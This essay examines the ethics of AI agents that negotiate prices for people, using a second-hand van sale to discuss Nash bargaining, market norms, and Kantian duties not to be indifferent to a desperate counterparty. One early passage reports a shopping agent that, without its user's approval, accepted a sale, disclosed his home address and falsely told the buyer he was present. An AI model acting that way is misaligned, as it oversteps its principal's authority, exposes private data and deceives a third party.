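# Ethical Norms for AI Agents That Bargain on Behalf of People

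## What it means for an AI agent to bargain for someone

An AI agent that bargains is a software system, usually running on a language model, that negotiates over a price or other terms and can conclude a deal without a person approving each step. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. The counterparty is the person or firm on the other side of the deal, who may negotiate directly or use another agent. The provider is the company that builds or supplies the agent, and it may have interests in the deal that neither the principal nor the counterparty shares.

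Estate agents, brokers and purchasing managers have long bargained with other people's money. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect people to use software for the same reasons they already use human intermediaries: its time costs less than theirs, it does the job better, or they would rather stay anonymous. They also expect people to hand over tasks they would never have attempted themselves. Few people would spend an afternoon arguing £15 off a phone bill, but an agent can try at almost no cost and try again next month.

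A principal needs an agent that is capable, knows what he wants, and is faithful to it. Knowing what he wants is harder than it looks. Shahidi and colleagues observe that an agent selling someone's house may only need to know how he would trade a higher price against a quicker sale. But no principal can spell out every case his agent might run into. A man who types "get me a van for as little as you can" has not said what to do if the seller turns out to be desperate, and quite possibly he has never thought about it.

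The person behind an agent also matters to the counterparty, who may concede more to the agent because she has that person in mind. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had people in a laboratory divide 100 points over up to three rounds of offers. Some faced another person, some faced an agent built on a GPT model, and some faced the same kind of agent knowing that its earnings might go to another participant. People offered more to a human opponent than to the agent. Telling them about the human beneficiary did not significantly raise their offers, but it made them significantly more willing to accept an unfair offer from the agent.

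### Bargaining agents in late 2026

Businesses were the early users of AI bargaining agents. Fu and colleagues list Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with suppliers (described by researchers in 2022); Nibble, a haggling bot that ASOS used with its customers (2024); and a bargaining agent on Xianyu, a Chinese online market for second-hand goods (2025).

Agents for ordinary consumers came later and have spread quickly. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can negotiate on a user's behalf, with benefits such as lowering a bill and "selling a car for more". OpenAI has since released a rival line of always-on helpers called dots. Muse reached the UK towards the end of the year, by which time Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Asos and several other companies had signed deals with Meta, according to LBC's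 *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta's AI assistant*. The company providing the shopper's agent therefore also has deals with the shops. These deals need not bias the agent's advice, but the shopper cannot easily check. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) make a more general point in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that someone who sends an agent to a store gets back a short list, never sees the products it dropped, and cannot tell whether the ranking reflects quality or a seller's payment.

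An early sale by Meta's AI agent, Muse, shows what can happen when an agent concludes a deal without approval. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto reviewer of consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the man arrived late at night, messaged him from Robb's account that Robb was there. Robb knew nothing about this. According to Meta's launch text, Muse comes back to the user for approval when it sends an email or makes a purchase, but it did not ask Robb before agreeing to the sale or disclosing his address. This wronged both Robb and the buyer, who had made the trip and was falsely told that Robb was there.

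How many people use such agents depends on what counts as use. Amazon's chief executive said that more than 350 million customers had used the company's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, within a year, according to Retail Dive. But at the British retailer John Lewis, searches from AI agents made up 2.5% of the total in September 2026, up from 0.3% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*.

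Most consumers trust AI to compare prices but not to place orders. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's digest of recent work by UK regulators, cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI with the first task and 11% with the second. In another survey it cites, 60% would stop using a shopping agent after a single mistake. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) cites a similar finding from the consultancy Accenture that one in ten consumers trusts an agent to complete a transaction without approval.

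Other surveys are much more favourable. Almost half of 2,000 British adults would trust AI to shop for them and pay, according to The Independent's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them*, and Quad's *How do consumers feel about AI shopping?* reports that 39% of Americans trust agents with everyday purchases. These figures call for some caution because a payments company and a marketing company sponsored the surveys, but more because stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour. In two surveys of 1,000 consumers each by Radial, a logistics firm, 58% were open to ordering through an AI assistant but only 6% had done so, according to CXM's *Consumers Will Let AI Shop for Them, Just Don't Touch the Card* (2026). Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports that 53% in the same research would insist on approving any purchase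 first.

In 2026, probably only about one in ten consumers or fewer let AI agents buy things unsupervised. Ordering at a posted price is also easier to delegate than bargaining, which requires an agent to decide what to concede, what to reveal and when to stop. UK regulators are nonetheless preparing for wider adoption, and in October they published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

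### The van sale

Suppose a buyer sends an AI agent to negotiate for a second-hand van, and the seller bargains in person. The buyer values the van at £9,000. If the negotiation fails, a dealer will pay the seller £6,000 for it.

The dealer's £6,000 is the seller's *outside option*, meaning what she gets if no deal is made. Her *reservation price*, the worst price she would accept rather than take the outside option, is therefore also £6,000. The buyer's outside option is to keep his money and go without, so his reservation price is the full £9,000. (If an identical van were for sale down the road at £8,000, he would pay this seller no more than £8,000. A good outside option strengthens whichever side has it.) The £3,000 gap between the two reservation prices is the *surplus*. Any price between £6,000 and £9,000 leaves both better off than no deal, and the price they agree on divides the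 surplus between them.

Which price should it be? The standard answer in economics is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, with each gain measured from that party's outside option. Write p for the price. If money is all that matters to both of them, the buyer gains 9,000 − p and the seller gains p − 6,000, so the quantity to maximise is

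(9,000 − p) × (p − 6,000).

The two gains always add up to £3,000, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Each party should therefore gain £1,500, which makes the price £7,500, the midpoint between the reservation prices. The product at that price is 2,250,000, compared with 2,000,000 at £7,000 or £8,000.

Nash proved that maximising the product is the only rule that meets four conditions. The chosen deal must leave no way to make one party better off without making the other worse off. Parties in identical positions must gain equally. Changing the units used to measure either party's benefit must not affect which deal is chosen. Removing deals that the rule would not have chosen must not change its choice. These conditions are modest, and together they give the rule a good claim to being even-handed.

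Some evidence also suggests that bargaining agents settle near the midpoint without being told to. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle as buyer and seller. They instructed each copy to be strategic and aggressive and to get the best price it could. In one set of trials, neither copy knew the other's limit, yet the average price still differed from the midpoint by no more than about 8.7% of the surplus, or roughly £260 on the van. The model is now several generations old, and two copies of it are evenly matched, so the result is weak evidence about unequal opponents. But it suggests that the midpoint is a reasonable first guess at what two competent agents would settle on.

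Now change the seller's circumstances and leave everything else alone.

In the *distress* version she needs cash within two days, and her only other offer in that time is £3,000 from a pawnbroker. Her reservation price drops to £3,000, the surplus grows to £6,000, and the midpoint falls to £6,000.

In the *injustice* version, local dealers turn her away because of her ethnicity, and there is no emergency. The figures are the same as in the distress version, so the best she can get without this buyer is again £3,000.

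| Version | Seller's outside option | Surplus | Midpoint price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | £6,000 (dealer) | £3,000 | £7,500 | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Distress | £3,000 (pawnbroker) | £6,000 | £6,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Injustice | £3,000 (dealers refuse her) | £6,000 | £6,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |

The buyer pays £1,500 less than in the ordinary version for the same van, which is worth just as much to him. His agent has not lied or made threats, and it has applied the same even-handed rule. He saves the £1,500 only because the seller's outside option is weaker, owing to her need in one case and other people's prejudice in the other.

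The last column of the table shows that, by the rule's own measure, the seller does better in the two bad versions. She gains £3,000 over her outside option, compared with £1,500 in the ordinary version, but she is £1,500 poorer than she would have been at the old price. This happens because the rule measures each party's gain from their outside option, and none of Nash's four conditions concerns how they came to have that option. If the buyer's agent offered her £7,500 in the distress version, the rule would count the deal as lopsided in her favour, £4,500 to £1,500, even though the buyer would do exactly as well as in the ordinary sale. Deng and colleagues call the midpoint the "fair price". That may be a natural name for it in the ordinary version, but in the other two it assumes that the midpoint is fair, which is what is in dispute.

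There is some evidence that people in real negotiations also respond to who can more easily walk away. In a 1996 experiment that Fu and colleagues summarise, changes in people's outside options moved their demands in the direction that theory predicts, though the demands did not match the predicted amounts exactly.

If anything, the midpoint overstates what the seller can expect, since it assumes that money is all that matters and that both sides can wait equally well. Neither assumption fits someone with a bill due in two days. Suppose the first pounds she receives above £3,000 matter far more to her than later ones, so that her benefit grows with the square root of her gain while the buyer's still grows pound for pound. The Nash solution then gives her a third of the surplus rather than half, and the price falls to £5,000. Her impatience would hurt her too. In the other standard model of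 bargaining, where the parties take turns making offers and lose something with every round, the less patient party gets a smaller share. The van example leaves out both complications, so the £1,500 that need costs her is a figure based on fairly gentle assumptions.

The buyer's agent may still be right to deal with her. At £6,000 she gets twice what the pawnbroker would give her, and if the agent withdraws, she is left with the pawnbroker. The agent could also choose a price other than the midpoint. It could offer the £7,500 she would have got in the ordinary version, or it could notice that she can hardly refuse and push the price down towards £3,000. All of these prices leave both parties better off than no deal.

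The case therefore raises the questions of what the buyer's agent may do when the seller's weak position would get the buyer a better price, and who should decide. The buyer has a claim to decide because it is his money, but he may never find out that the seller was in trouble. The provider could set a default, but it would apply to every sale its agents handle, on behalf of principals who never chose it. Lawmakers could set one rule for all providers, or the agent could be left to judge when the seller mentions that she needs the cash by Thursday.

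## What market norms allow a bargainer to do

A buyer's agent that tries to get the van for less than £7,500 is doing what most people expect of a van buyer. Market norms, the shared rules for trading at arm's length, let each side pursue its own gain so long as it avoids force and fraud. This permission is unusual. Most people would think less of a man who found out the least his sister would take for her van and offered her £50 more, but would hardly notice if he did the same to a stranger. The reasons for treating the two cases differently also determine how far the permission extends.

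### Anderson's account of market norms

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave an influential description of these norms in her book *Value in Ethics and Economics*. In the chapter *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, Anderson (1993) argued that liberals who care about freedom, and who accept that people value things in different ways, should set stricter limits on markets than they usually have. A course handout, *Anderson's criticism of markets*, lists the five features she uses to identify market goods and the norms that suit them, all of which are present in the ordinary van sale: they are impersonal, egoistic, exclusive, want-regarding, and oriented to "exit" rather than "voice".

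It is *impersonal* because the buyer need not know or care who the seller is. In Anderson's words, each party sees the relation as "merely a means to the satisfaction of ends". It is *egoistic* because the buyer wants a low price, the seller wants a high one, and each expects the other to look after their own interests. It is *exclusive* because whoever gets the van can keep its benefits to himself.

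It is *want-regarding* because the price depends on what people want and will pay for, not on why they want it. The buyer's £9,000 counts the same whether he plans to deliver meals to housebound pensioners or go surfing. As Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* points out, markets let people who disagree about what a thing is worth, or what it means, trade to their mutual benefit. But because the reasons behind a want don't affect the price, the seller's need for money counts only through the lowest offer she would take, as in the distress version.

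Lastly, the sale is oriented to *exit*. If the seller dislikes an offer she can leave, but she has no say in how the buyer arrives at his offers. (A member of a housing co-operative, by contrast, can stand up at a meeting and object, which is what Anderson means by voice.)

Real markets are often less impersonal than this. Many traders know each other, and total anonymity is quite rare according to *On the Social Structure of Markets*. A garage that buys from the same supplier every year has reasons a one-off buyer lacks to bargain less hard with him. Anderson's account is best read as describing a pure type, one that a private sale between strangers comes close to.

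Some of Anderson's critics think she makes trade sound morally second-rate. Santori (2024), in *The Market in the Kingdom of Ends*, reads her as saying that a trader uses the other party as a mere tool. That goes further than the words quoted above, which concern how each party views the *relation*. I can treat a purchase as merely a way to get a van without treating the seller that way. Anderson mainly asks which goods people should buy and sell at all. She does not object to a market in vans, and how a bargainer may behave within one is a separate question.

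### Three justifications for seeking one's own gain

**Efficiency.** The most developed justification appeals to what markets do for everyone. Maguire, in *Efficient Markets and Alienation*, sets out the argument with some care, although his aim is to show what it costs. In outline:

1. Prices in a competitive market carry information about how scarce things are and how much people value them. No trader could gather all of this on his own.
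2. Traders who respond to prices by seeking their own gain move resources towards the uses people value most, without having to know who those people are.
3. If everyone does this under the right conditions, the result is *Pareto-efficient*: nobody could gain any more without someone else losing.
4. Given decent political institutions, a system that works this way serves the common good.
5. So traders may seek their own gain, and they should not keep stopping to weigh each other's interests.

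The last step needs a reason why a bargainer shouldn't seek a profit and also be kind. Maguire replies on the argument's behalf that kindness in pricing counts people's interests twice, since the price already reflects them. He imagines a firm that refuses to undercut a rival because the rival would have to cut salaries. The rival's staff benefit, but customers keep paying too much for goods that someone else could make with fewer resources. Similarly, a person who sells below the market price to a buyer he feels sorry for may be depriving a needier person he has never met.

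None of this requires traders to be selfish. Someone could seek profit because he believes the system serves the common good, and he could stop if he came to think otherwise. But the argument relies on the conditions in step 3, which exposes it to what economists call the problem of the second best. When one condition for an ideal outcome fails, meeting the others does not necessarily bring the outcome closer. Maguire takes this to show that the efficiency argument gives no direct support to traders who mix profit with concern for others. It seems to me just as much a problem for pure profit-seeking in an imperfect market, such as the one where most people buy their vans.

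**A division of moral labour.** Another justification is that correcting unfairness is the state's job. Whether the seller has a fair share of society's resources depends on her income, savings and schooling, and on what everyone else has. The buyer knows almost none of this. The state knows more, and it can tax everyone by the same rules. If individual traders had to correct unfairness, what the seller ended up with would depend on whether she happened to meet a generous buyer. So it is better for traders to follow the law and for taxes and public services to deal with the results.

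Jütten (2025), in *The market antinomy*, finds versions of this view in the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Joseph Heath. Habermas said that speculators in the 2008 financial crisis had acted within the law and the accepted logic of profit, and that politicians should respond with enforceable rules instead of moral lectures. (Jütten adds that many of the practices turned out to be illegal.) On this view, market outcomes are neither just nor unjust, and redistribution is a matter of justice but happens after trading.

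The argument assumes that the state does its part. Where there is no welfare system, a trader cannot leave fairness to it. A later payment also might not repair every wrong. Satz (2010), in *Noxious Markets*, argues that an exchange based on desperation or humiliation is not an exchange between equals, and that it damages the parties' standing as well as their finances. If she is right, a later welfare payment would make the seller less poor without making the original deal acceptable.

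**Mutual benefit.** The economists Luigino Bruni and Robert Sugden reject the picture of the trader as someone who cares only about himself. In their view the purpose of a market is mutual benefit, and a good trader is someone whose character serves that purpose. He wants to gain, but he also intends the other side to gain. Calderón Gómez, Talisse and Weymark (2020), in *Market Virtues and Respect for Human Dignity*, discuss the eight virtues that Bruni and Sugden attribute to such a person:

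- dealing with anyone on equal terms (*universality*);
- looking out for opportunities to trade;
- respecting other people's tastes;
- trusting others and being trustworthy;
- accepting competition;
- not expecting others to meet one's wants for nothing (*self-help*);
- seeing others as potential partners, not rivals (*non-rivalry*);
- not expecting the market to reward what one deserves (*stoicism about reward*).

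This picture is more attractive than the egoistic one, but it does not always help the weaker party. The dealers who turn the seller away in the injustice version violate universality, but under stoicism she should not complain about a low price by saying that she deserved a higher one.

Intending the other side's benefit can mean more than one thing. Calderón Gómez and colleagues give the example of a baker who will trade a loaf for at least one bottle of wine, and a vintner who will give up to two. If the baker wants the vintner to benefit only because he would otherwise get no wine, he is still treating her as a tool. He respects her dignity only if he also cares whether the deal is good for her. In earlier work, Bruni and Sugden described something closer to this second attitude. They called it mutual assistance, in which each party consciously means to be useful to the other. It is unclear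 which of the two attitudes Bruni and Sugden have in mind when they list the virtues.

Santori defends the stronger reading with an example from Kant's lectures of 1784. Kant agrees to pay a servant 20 reichsthalers a year, and then prices rise so much that the servant can no longer live on that wage. If Kant keeps paying 20, he honours the agreement and does the servant no wrong in law. But he does not act equitably, because he knows the servant agreed to that sum on the assumption that it would be enough. Santori infers from this a duty to honour the spirit of a mutually beneficial contract as well as its letter. This duty is narrower than the general duty to help others that Kant also defended, since a trader owes it only to the person he is trading with.

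A buyer's agent could easily break this duty. Suppose the seller agrees to £7,500 on the obvious understanding that the buyer will collect the van, but the written terms mention only "transfer of the vehicle". An agent that then insists she drive it 200 miles to him complies with the written terms but violates the spirit of the deal. Santori's duty does not fix the price, because it allows some latitude, it covers conduct during the transaction and not the parties' starting positions, and every price between £6,000 and £9,000 benefits them both.

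### Heath's market-failures approach

Heath accepts the efficiency argument and uses it to limit how traders may seek profit. If they may seek profit because competition makes everyone better off, that reason does not justify profiting by undermining competition. This is the core of his *market-failures approach* to business ethics.

Heath addresses his view mainly to company managers. As Maguire summarises it, a manager should pursue her firm's profit while obeying the law, keeping her contracts, and observing some further limits that the law may not impose. She should not collude with rivals to keep prices up, or take advantage of customers' ignorance by misrepresenting what she sells. Jütten adds that Heath's traders should, with some exceptions, keep to the spirit of the rules that make markets efficient, even when they find a loophole. This is stricter than it may sound, since a standard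 text on business strategy, as Jütten notes, treats raising barriers against new competitors as an important way to stay ahead.

Within those limits Heath allows a lot. He describes the market as a staged competition in which some everyday moral rules are relaxed, which he calls "deontic weakening". Traders often mislead each other about their intentions, withhold information and disregard one another's losses, and Jütten describes all of this as permissible on such a view if it stays within the rules of the game. (Albert Carr's well-known defence of bluffing in business rests on a similar comparison with games.)

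In the van example, this approach leads to sensible rules, all of which follow from what makes competition work. The buyer's agent may compare prices, turn down a bad offer and buy from someone else, but it may not agree with other buyers' agents to keep their offers down. The seller may not hide a cracked gearbox.

The van sale also leaves open which price the agent may push for. Suppose it gets the van for £6,100 in the ordinary version, so the buyer gains £2,900 and the seller £100. This looks harsh, but it is Pareto-efficient, because any higher price would help the seller only by costing the buyer the same amount. The same is true of £7,500, £8,900 and every other price between the reservation prices, since each moves the van to the person who values it more. The efficiency argument therefore gives the agent no reason to choose or avoid the harsh price, and a permission based on efficiency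 does not cover how the gains are split.

However, hard bargaining can be inefficient if it prevents a deal. For example, an agent might be able to settle at £7,500 for certain, or make a final offer of £6,100 that the seller has a 60% chance of accepting, which leaves a 40% chance of no deal.

| | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle at £7,500 | £1,500 | £1,500 | £3,000 |
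| Final offer of £6,100 | £1,740 | £60 | £1,800 |

The buyer does better on average with the hard offer, but the buyer and seller together lose £1,200. This is a real objection to hard bargaining, but only because hard bargaining risks losing the sale. If the agent could work out exactly how low the seller would go, it could take almost the whole surplus without that risk, and the outcome would be perfectly efficient. This is a problem for anyone relying on efficiency to restrain AI agents, because the restraint weakens as agents get better at reading people.

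A defender of Heath might reply that the wide gap between the reservation prices is itself a market failure. If a dozen people wanted the van, the seller could play them off against each other, and no one would get it for £6,100. An agent that pushes for that price is taking advantage of the lack of competition, much as a monopolist does. I think this is the best way to extend Heath's approach to the split, but the analogy is incomplete. Economists usually call monopoly inefficient because high prices put off customers who would gladly have paid what the goods cost to make. Here there is only one van, and the trade does happen. The objection might still apply over time if owners who expected such treatment stopped offering their vans for sale, but someone would have to check whether they do.

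Maguire draws a distinction that helps explain the argument's limits. In some accounts of efficient markets, traders take prices as given and respond to them, so nobody is pressuring anyone. In others, traders create prices by bargaining, which requires them to study the other party's situation and treat her as an adversary. The van sale is the second kind. Maguire compares an adversarial trader to a lawyer who believes in the trial system and so defends a client she knows is guilty. Unlike a trial, though, a private van sale usually has no judge and no lawyer on either side.

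### Is the market a moral order at all?

Moral judgements may not apply to prices, in which case the search for a fair split is a mistake. Jütten examines a long dispute over this question. The philosopher Axel Honneth, on one side, holds that markets depend on shared moral norms for their legitimacy. He thinks a seller should be motivated by her customers' needs because that is her duty, not just because it is good business. Honneth points to people who have fought for such norms, from nineteenth-century bread rioters to consumer co-operatives and the fair-trade movement. He concedes that present-day markets mostly fail to meet these norms, but thinks people can appeal to them when criticising that failure.

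Habermas and Heath take the other side. Habermas argues that money coordinates huge numbers of people without requiring them to agree on anything or understand the system they are part of. Orchestral violinists, for example, earn little despite their rare skill because there are too many of them for the number of concerts people will pay for. Nobody decides that they should earn little, and Heath would deny that their low pay expresses any view of their worth.

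Jütten thinks that most of us believe both sides, depending on how we look at a case. A very high price for a life-saving drug seems heartless when we think of the patients and unavoidable when we think of research costs and competition. He sides with the view that markets are a moral order, drawing on P. F. Strawson's argument that we cannot give up *reactive attitudes* such as resentment and gratitude for long, whatever theory we hold. Jütten observes that people who fully understand why nurses are badly paid are still outraged by it. Markets affect people's status too much for anyone to stop judging what happens in them.

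I find this a persuasive explanation of why people will not stop making moral judgements about trade, but it does not show which of those judgements are correct. Jütten also says he is asking whether moral concepts apply to markets, not whether any particular deal is right or wrong. A permission to bargain hard is itself a moral rule, so even if markets are a moral order, that order may allow a price of £6,100. A single van sale also affects the seller's status far less than her job does.

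His argument does mean that the buyer cannot dismiss the seller's resentment by saying that business is business. It is less clear how she will react to an AI agent, since resentment is an attitude towards someone responsible. She may blame the buyer, who might not know what his agent did, or the company that built the agent, or no one in particular.

The philosopher Waheed Hussain's *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023) treats markets as systems of governance that need a justification as much as states do, even though no one in particular gives the orders. Hussain also worried about institutions that set people against each other, so that one person can secure something important only if another goes without. An ordinary van sale is a mild case at most, because both parties gain from it. But once they are sure to trade, the seller loses every pound the buyer saves. Bruni and Sugden's advice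 to see others as partners therefore fits the decision to trade, while Hussain's worry applies to how the parties divide the surplus. That worry becomes more serious as the money at stake matters more to one of the parties.

### What the permission presupposes

The justifications for letting a bargainer seek his own gain differ, but they rely on much the same background conditions. The case is strong when those conditions hold, though it doesn't determine a particular price. It weakens when they fail, and can lose most of its force.

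**Real alternatives.** Being able to walk away protects only someone who has an alternative. The seller's agreement to the deal is not enough, because people always choose from limited options and, as *What Do Markets Do?* points out, "voluntary" cannot mean "unconstrained". Satz gives a more useful standard in her discussion of a very poor person who sells something at a fire-sale price. He may well be better off for it, but he has accepted an offer that nobody with a decent alternative would take. The dealer's £6,000 gives the seller a decent alternative in the ordinary version, but the pawnbroker's £3,000 probably does not. A seller can also have fewer alternatives than it appears if many buyers use agents that behave in the same way.

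**Adequate information.** If a party is wrong about what she is selling or what the deal will lead to, her agreement is poor evidence that the deal benefits her. All real markets involve some ignorance, so the condition cannot require full knowledge. Satz is most concerned about ignorance that is likely to lead to serious harm, which she notes may be more common when the consequences come long after the agreement. In a van sale, the main worry is probably that the seller doesn't know the going rate, since she may have looked at only three listings while the agent has compared thousands.

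**Competence** requires each side to be able to understand the terms and judge whether they serve its interests. The concern is usually about the counterparty, but Satz also applies it to anyone who depends on others to trade for them. Her main example is child labour, where parents sell their children's time and may do so against the children's interests. An adult who uses software to buy a van has far less at stake, but he also relies on a judgement other than his own about what is good for him. The man in Toronto whose agent sold his keyboard did not make the bargain himself.

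**Background justice.** Pareto efficiency doesn't measure whether what people own when trading begins is fair, so an outcome can be efficient while some people have almost nothing. Satz cites a famine in Bangladesh during which rice became too expensive for the poor. Richer households received rice from their tenants as rent, so they had enough to eat and a surplus to sell at the higher price. The division of moral labour deals with such cases only if someone actually does the state's share. In the injustice version of the van sale, the law and the seller's fellow traders have already failed her.

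It would be unreasonable to expect every van buyer to investigate all this before making an offer, since he will rarely know how the seller came by her options and she may not want to tell him. The sensible reading is that he may assume the conditions hold unless he has reason to doubt it. How confident he can be depends on what he or his agent has learned about her, including anything she lets slip while they bargain.

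## Ignoring another person's ends and being indifferent to them

Two van buyers might both think only about getting a low price. If the seller mentioned that she needed the money to avoid eviction, the first would stop and reconsider, while the second would keep bargaining. In an ordinary sale, she mentions nothing like this, and the buyers behave identically. The difference still matters because the permission to seek one's own gain depends on conditions that sometimes fail, and only the first buyer would respond if they did.

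A person's *ends* are the goals she has set for herself and the needs she cannot do without. Someone *ignores* her ends when he leaves them out of a decision but stays ready to count them if certain facts appear, such as a basic need being at stake. Such a fact is called a *trigger condition*. Someone is *indifferent* to her ends when he has a standing disposition to act the same way whatever the facts about them are. Indifference therefore covers every case he might face, including those that never arise, whereas ignoring can describe a single decision.

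The definition of indifference has to allow for someone who wants to know another person's ends only in order to use them. If a seller must have cash by Thursday, an indifferent buyer would still like to know, because it helps him judge how low she will go, and he changes his offer only for that reason. He is indifferent because her need could never matter to him for her sake.

This qualification helps with a claim by the legal scholar Nathan Oman, who argues in *The Dignity of Commerce* (2016) that commerce is impossible for someone indifferent to the concerns of his trading partner. According to Oman, gentlemen despised tradesmen as servile because tradesmen depended on satisfying other people, whom aristocrats could afford to disregard. He does not mean that traders love their customers, and he is right that they must pay attention to them. But an indifferent buyer can also be very attentive,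 just as an angler pays close attention to what trout like to eat. The pressure to satisfy the other side is also weakest where it would help most, since a seller whose only alternative is a pawnbroker will accept a poor offer.

Ignoring another person's ends and being indifferent to them both differ from malice, partiality and altruism. A malicious buyer gives the seller's ends negative weight and would give up something to see her lose. A partial buyer gives his own ends more weight than hers, and may or may not give hers any. An altruistic buyer gives her ends some weight in every sale, even when nothing is wrong.

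### Kant's duty to help, and Stohr's stricter duty

The idea that people may often leave others' ends aside, but may never be indifferent to them, comes from work on Kant's duty of beneficence, the duty to make other people's happiness one of one's own ends. Kant asks us to imagine a man who violates nobody's rights and never helps anyone. A world where everyone lived like that could exist, but the man cannot consistently will it, because he will sometimes need help.

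Kant calls this a *wide* duty, meaning that people must adopt an end but may choose whom to help, how, and (on many readings) how much. A *strict* duty, such as the duty not to make false promises, leaves no such choice. The latitude of wide duties worries critics. As Formosa and Sticker point out in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, someone who resolved to help one person once in his life might pass the test in the last paragraph. The philosopher Brad Hooker asks whether a man who saved a life this morning may decline to save another this afternoon when doing so would require no sacrifice.

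Karen Stohr answered this worry in a 2011 article, *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, and Stohr (2023), in *Kant, Vice, and Global Poverty*, restates her position. With one step borrowed from Barbara Herman, another Kantian philosopher, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a wide duty to make other people's ends their own.
2. To adopt an end in this way is to treat certain facts as always relevant to one's decisions, although they will not always settle them. (This is Herman's step.)
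3. Someone to whom another person's ends could never be relevant has therefore not adopted the end at all. He fails to treat her as someone who sets ends that matter.
4. Latitude covers how to pursue the end, not whether to have it. So the duty not to be indifferent is strict, even though the duty to help is wide.
5. Helping becomes obligatory when it is the only way not to be indifferent.

Stohr says that we are not always required to help, but that "we are always required not to be indifferent" (2011, quoted in Formosa and Sticker).

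Under this argument, people have to do little for others most of the time. Kant wrote that the interest he must take in a stranger is "as slight as an interest can be", and that in benevolence he is closest to himself. Formosa and Sticker conclude that we may put our own ends first as long as we are not indifferent to others. A van buyer may therefore seek a low price without considering what the seller will do with the money. The strict duty also gives her no right to the seller's help. Sticker (2019) explains in *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds* that, on Kant's view, people in distress have such a right only if someone has promised to help them or has a contract or role that requires it.

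Stohr uses "indifference" more broadly than it is defined above. For her it is a general failure to respond adequately to others' needs, rights or reasonable demands, and it comes in degrees. She thinks most well-off people are moved by the suffering of the very poor, but not enough. If an agent's trigger conditions make it reconsider only when a seller says she is about to die, the agent is not indifferent by the narrower definition, but Stohr would surely call its response inadequate.

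### What should count as a trigger

Herman's 1984 article *Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons* suggests a fairly narrow condition for when one person must help another. It distinguishes mutual aid, which is a duty, from kindness. Mutual aid concerns what Kant called *true needs*, which Herman takes to be the needs a person must meet to keep reasoning and setting ends at all. Anyone could become unable to meet these needs, so everyone belongs to a community whose members must be ready to help each other. On this view, it matters why the seller needs cash within two days. The condition is probably met if she will otherwise lose her home, but it is not met if she wants to put down a deposit on a holiday, however badly she wants to go.

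Sticker relies on distress rather than true needs. Kant left it to each person to judge what his own true needs were, so they do not supply an objective list. "Distress" is Sticker's translation of the German word *Noth*, and it means a serious need, though not always an immediate one. He argues that distress is part of the reason we have a duty of beneficence. A person could consistently will a world where nobody helped anyone else move a piano, but not one where nobody would help him in serious trouble. If fear of distress grounds the duty, distress should also guide us in applying it.

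Stohr also denies that the duty rests on true needs. Her test is whether failing to respond would amount to indifference. Because she includes rights and reasonable demands, the test could apply to the injustice version of the van sale, where the seller has no emergency. Herman has since moved in a similar direction. In the abstract of a talk, *Challenges of Beneficence*, Herman proposes focusing on a person's ends rather than needs, and replaces the single duty to assist with three.

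Distress is probably the safest trigger for an agent designer to start with, since all of these views would cover a seller facing eviction. But no list of triggers will be complete. Sticker repeats Kant's argument that rules cannot fully determine judgement, because applying a rule takes judgement, and a rule for applying that rule would need another rule, and so on. For example, a seller who writes "the funeral is on Friday and they want paying first" may not use any word on the designer's list.

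Most of these arguments also differ from the van sale because they concern a passer-by who could help but doesn't, and who gains nothing from the other person's trouble. In the distress version, the buyer pays £1,500 less because of the seller's trouble. Sticker notes that this kind of difference matters. Someone who leaves a child to drown while she practises the violin does something terrible, but she is not using the child, whereas someone who leaves the child to drown so that he can film it and sell the video is treating the child as a mere means.

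### Treating someone merely as a means

Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids treating people merely as means, but it does not forbid using them. A passenger uses a bus driver to get across town, and the driver has little reason to complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes one account on which you use someone if you intentionally do something to or with her for an end of yours, and you intend her presence or participation to contribute to that end. The van buyer and seller use each other in this sense. It is harder to say what "merely" adds.

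One suggestion is that you treat someone merely as a means if she cannot share your end without giving up ends she wants to keep. A lender who needs his money back, for example, cannot share a borrower's end of never repaying it. But this test is far too strict for bargaining. The seller cannot share the buyer's end of paying her as little as possible, so every haggler would be in the wrong. The encyclopedia raises the same problem about competitors who each want to be the sole winner.

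Tests based on consent have the opposite fault. In Onora O'Neill's version, the test is whether the other person could avoid being used by refusing. This rules out robbery and fraud, but it allows the distress sale at any price, because the seller can refuse and go to the pawnbroker. Requiring her actual, informed agreement does not help much. In an example from the encyclopedia, a rich man offers to pay for the education of a poor mother's children if she will be his personal slave. Even if she fully understood the offer and accepted it, many people would say he is just using her.

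The philosopher Robert Audi gives the most useful account for distinguishing the two. He holds that you treat a person merely as a means when you deal with her for instrumental reasons, have no concern for any other aspect of what you are doing, and have "a disposition not to acquire such a concern". A buyer who ignores the seller's ends may meet the first two conditions, since he wants a van and isn't thinking about her. He doesn't meet the third, because he would start to care if he learned that she was in trouble. An indifferent buyer meets all three conditions.

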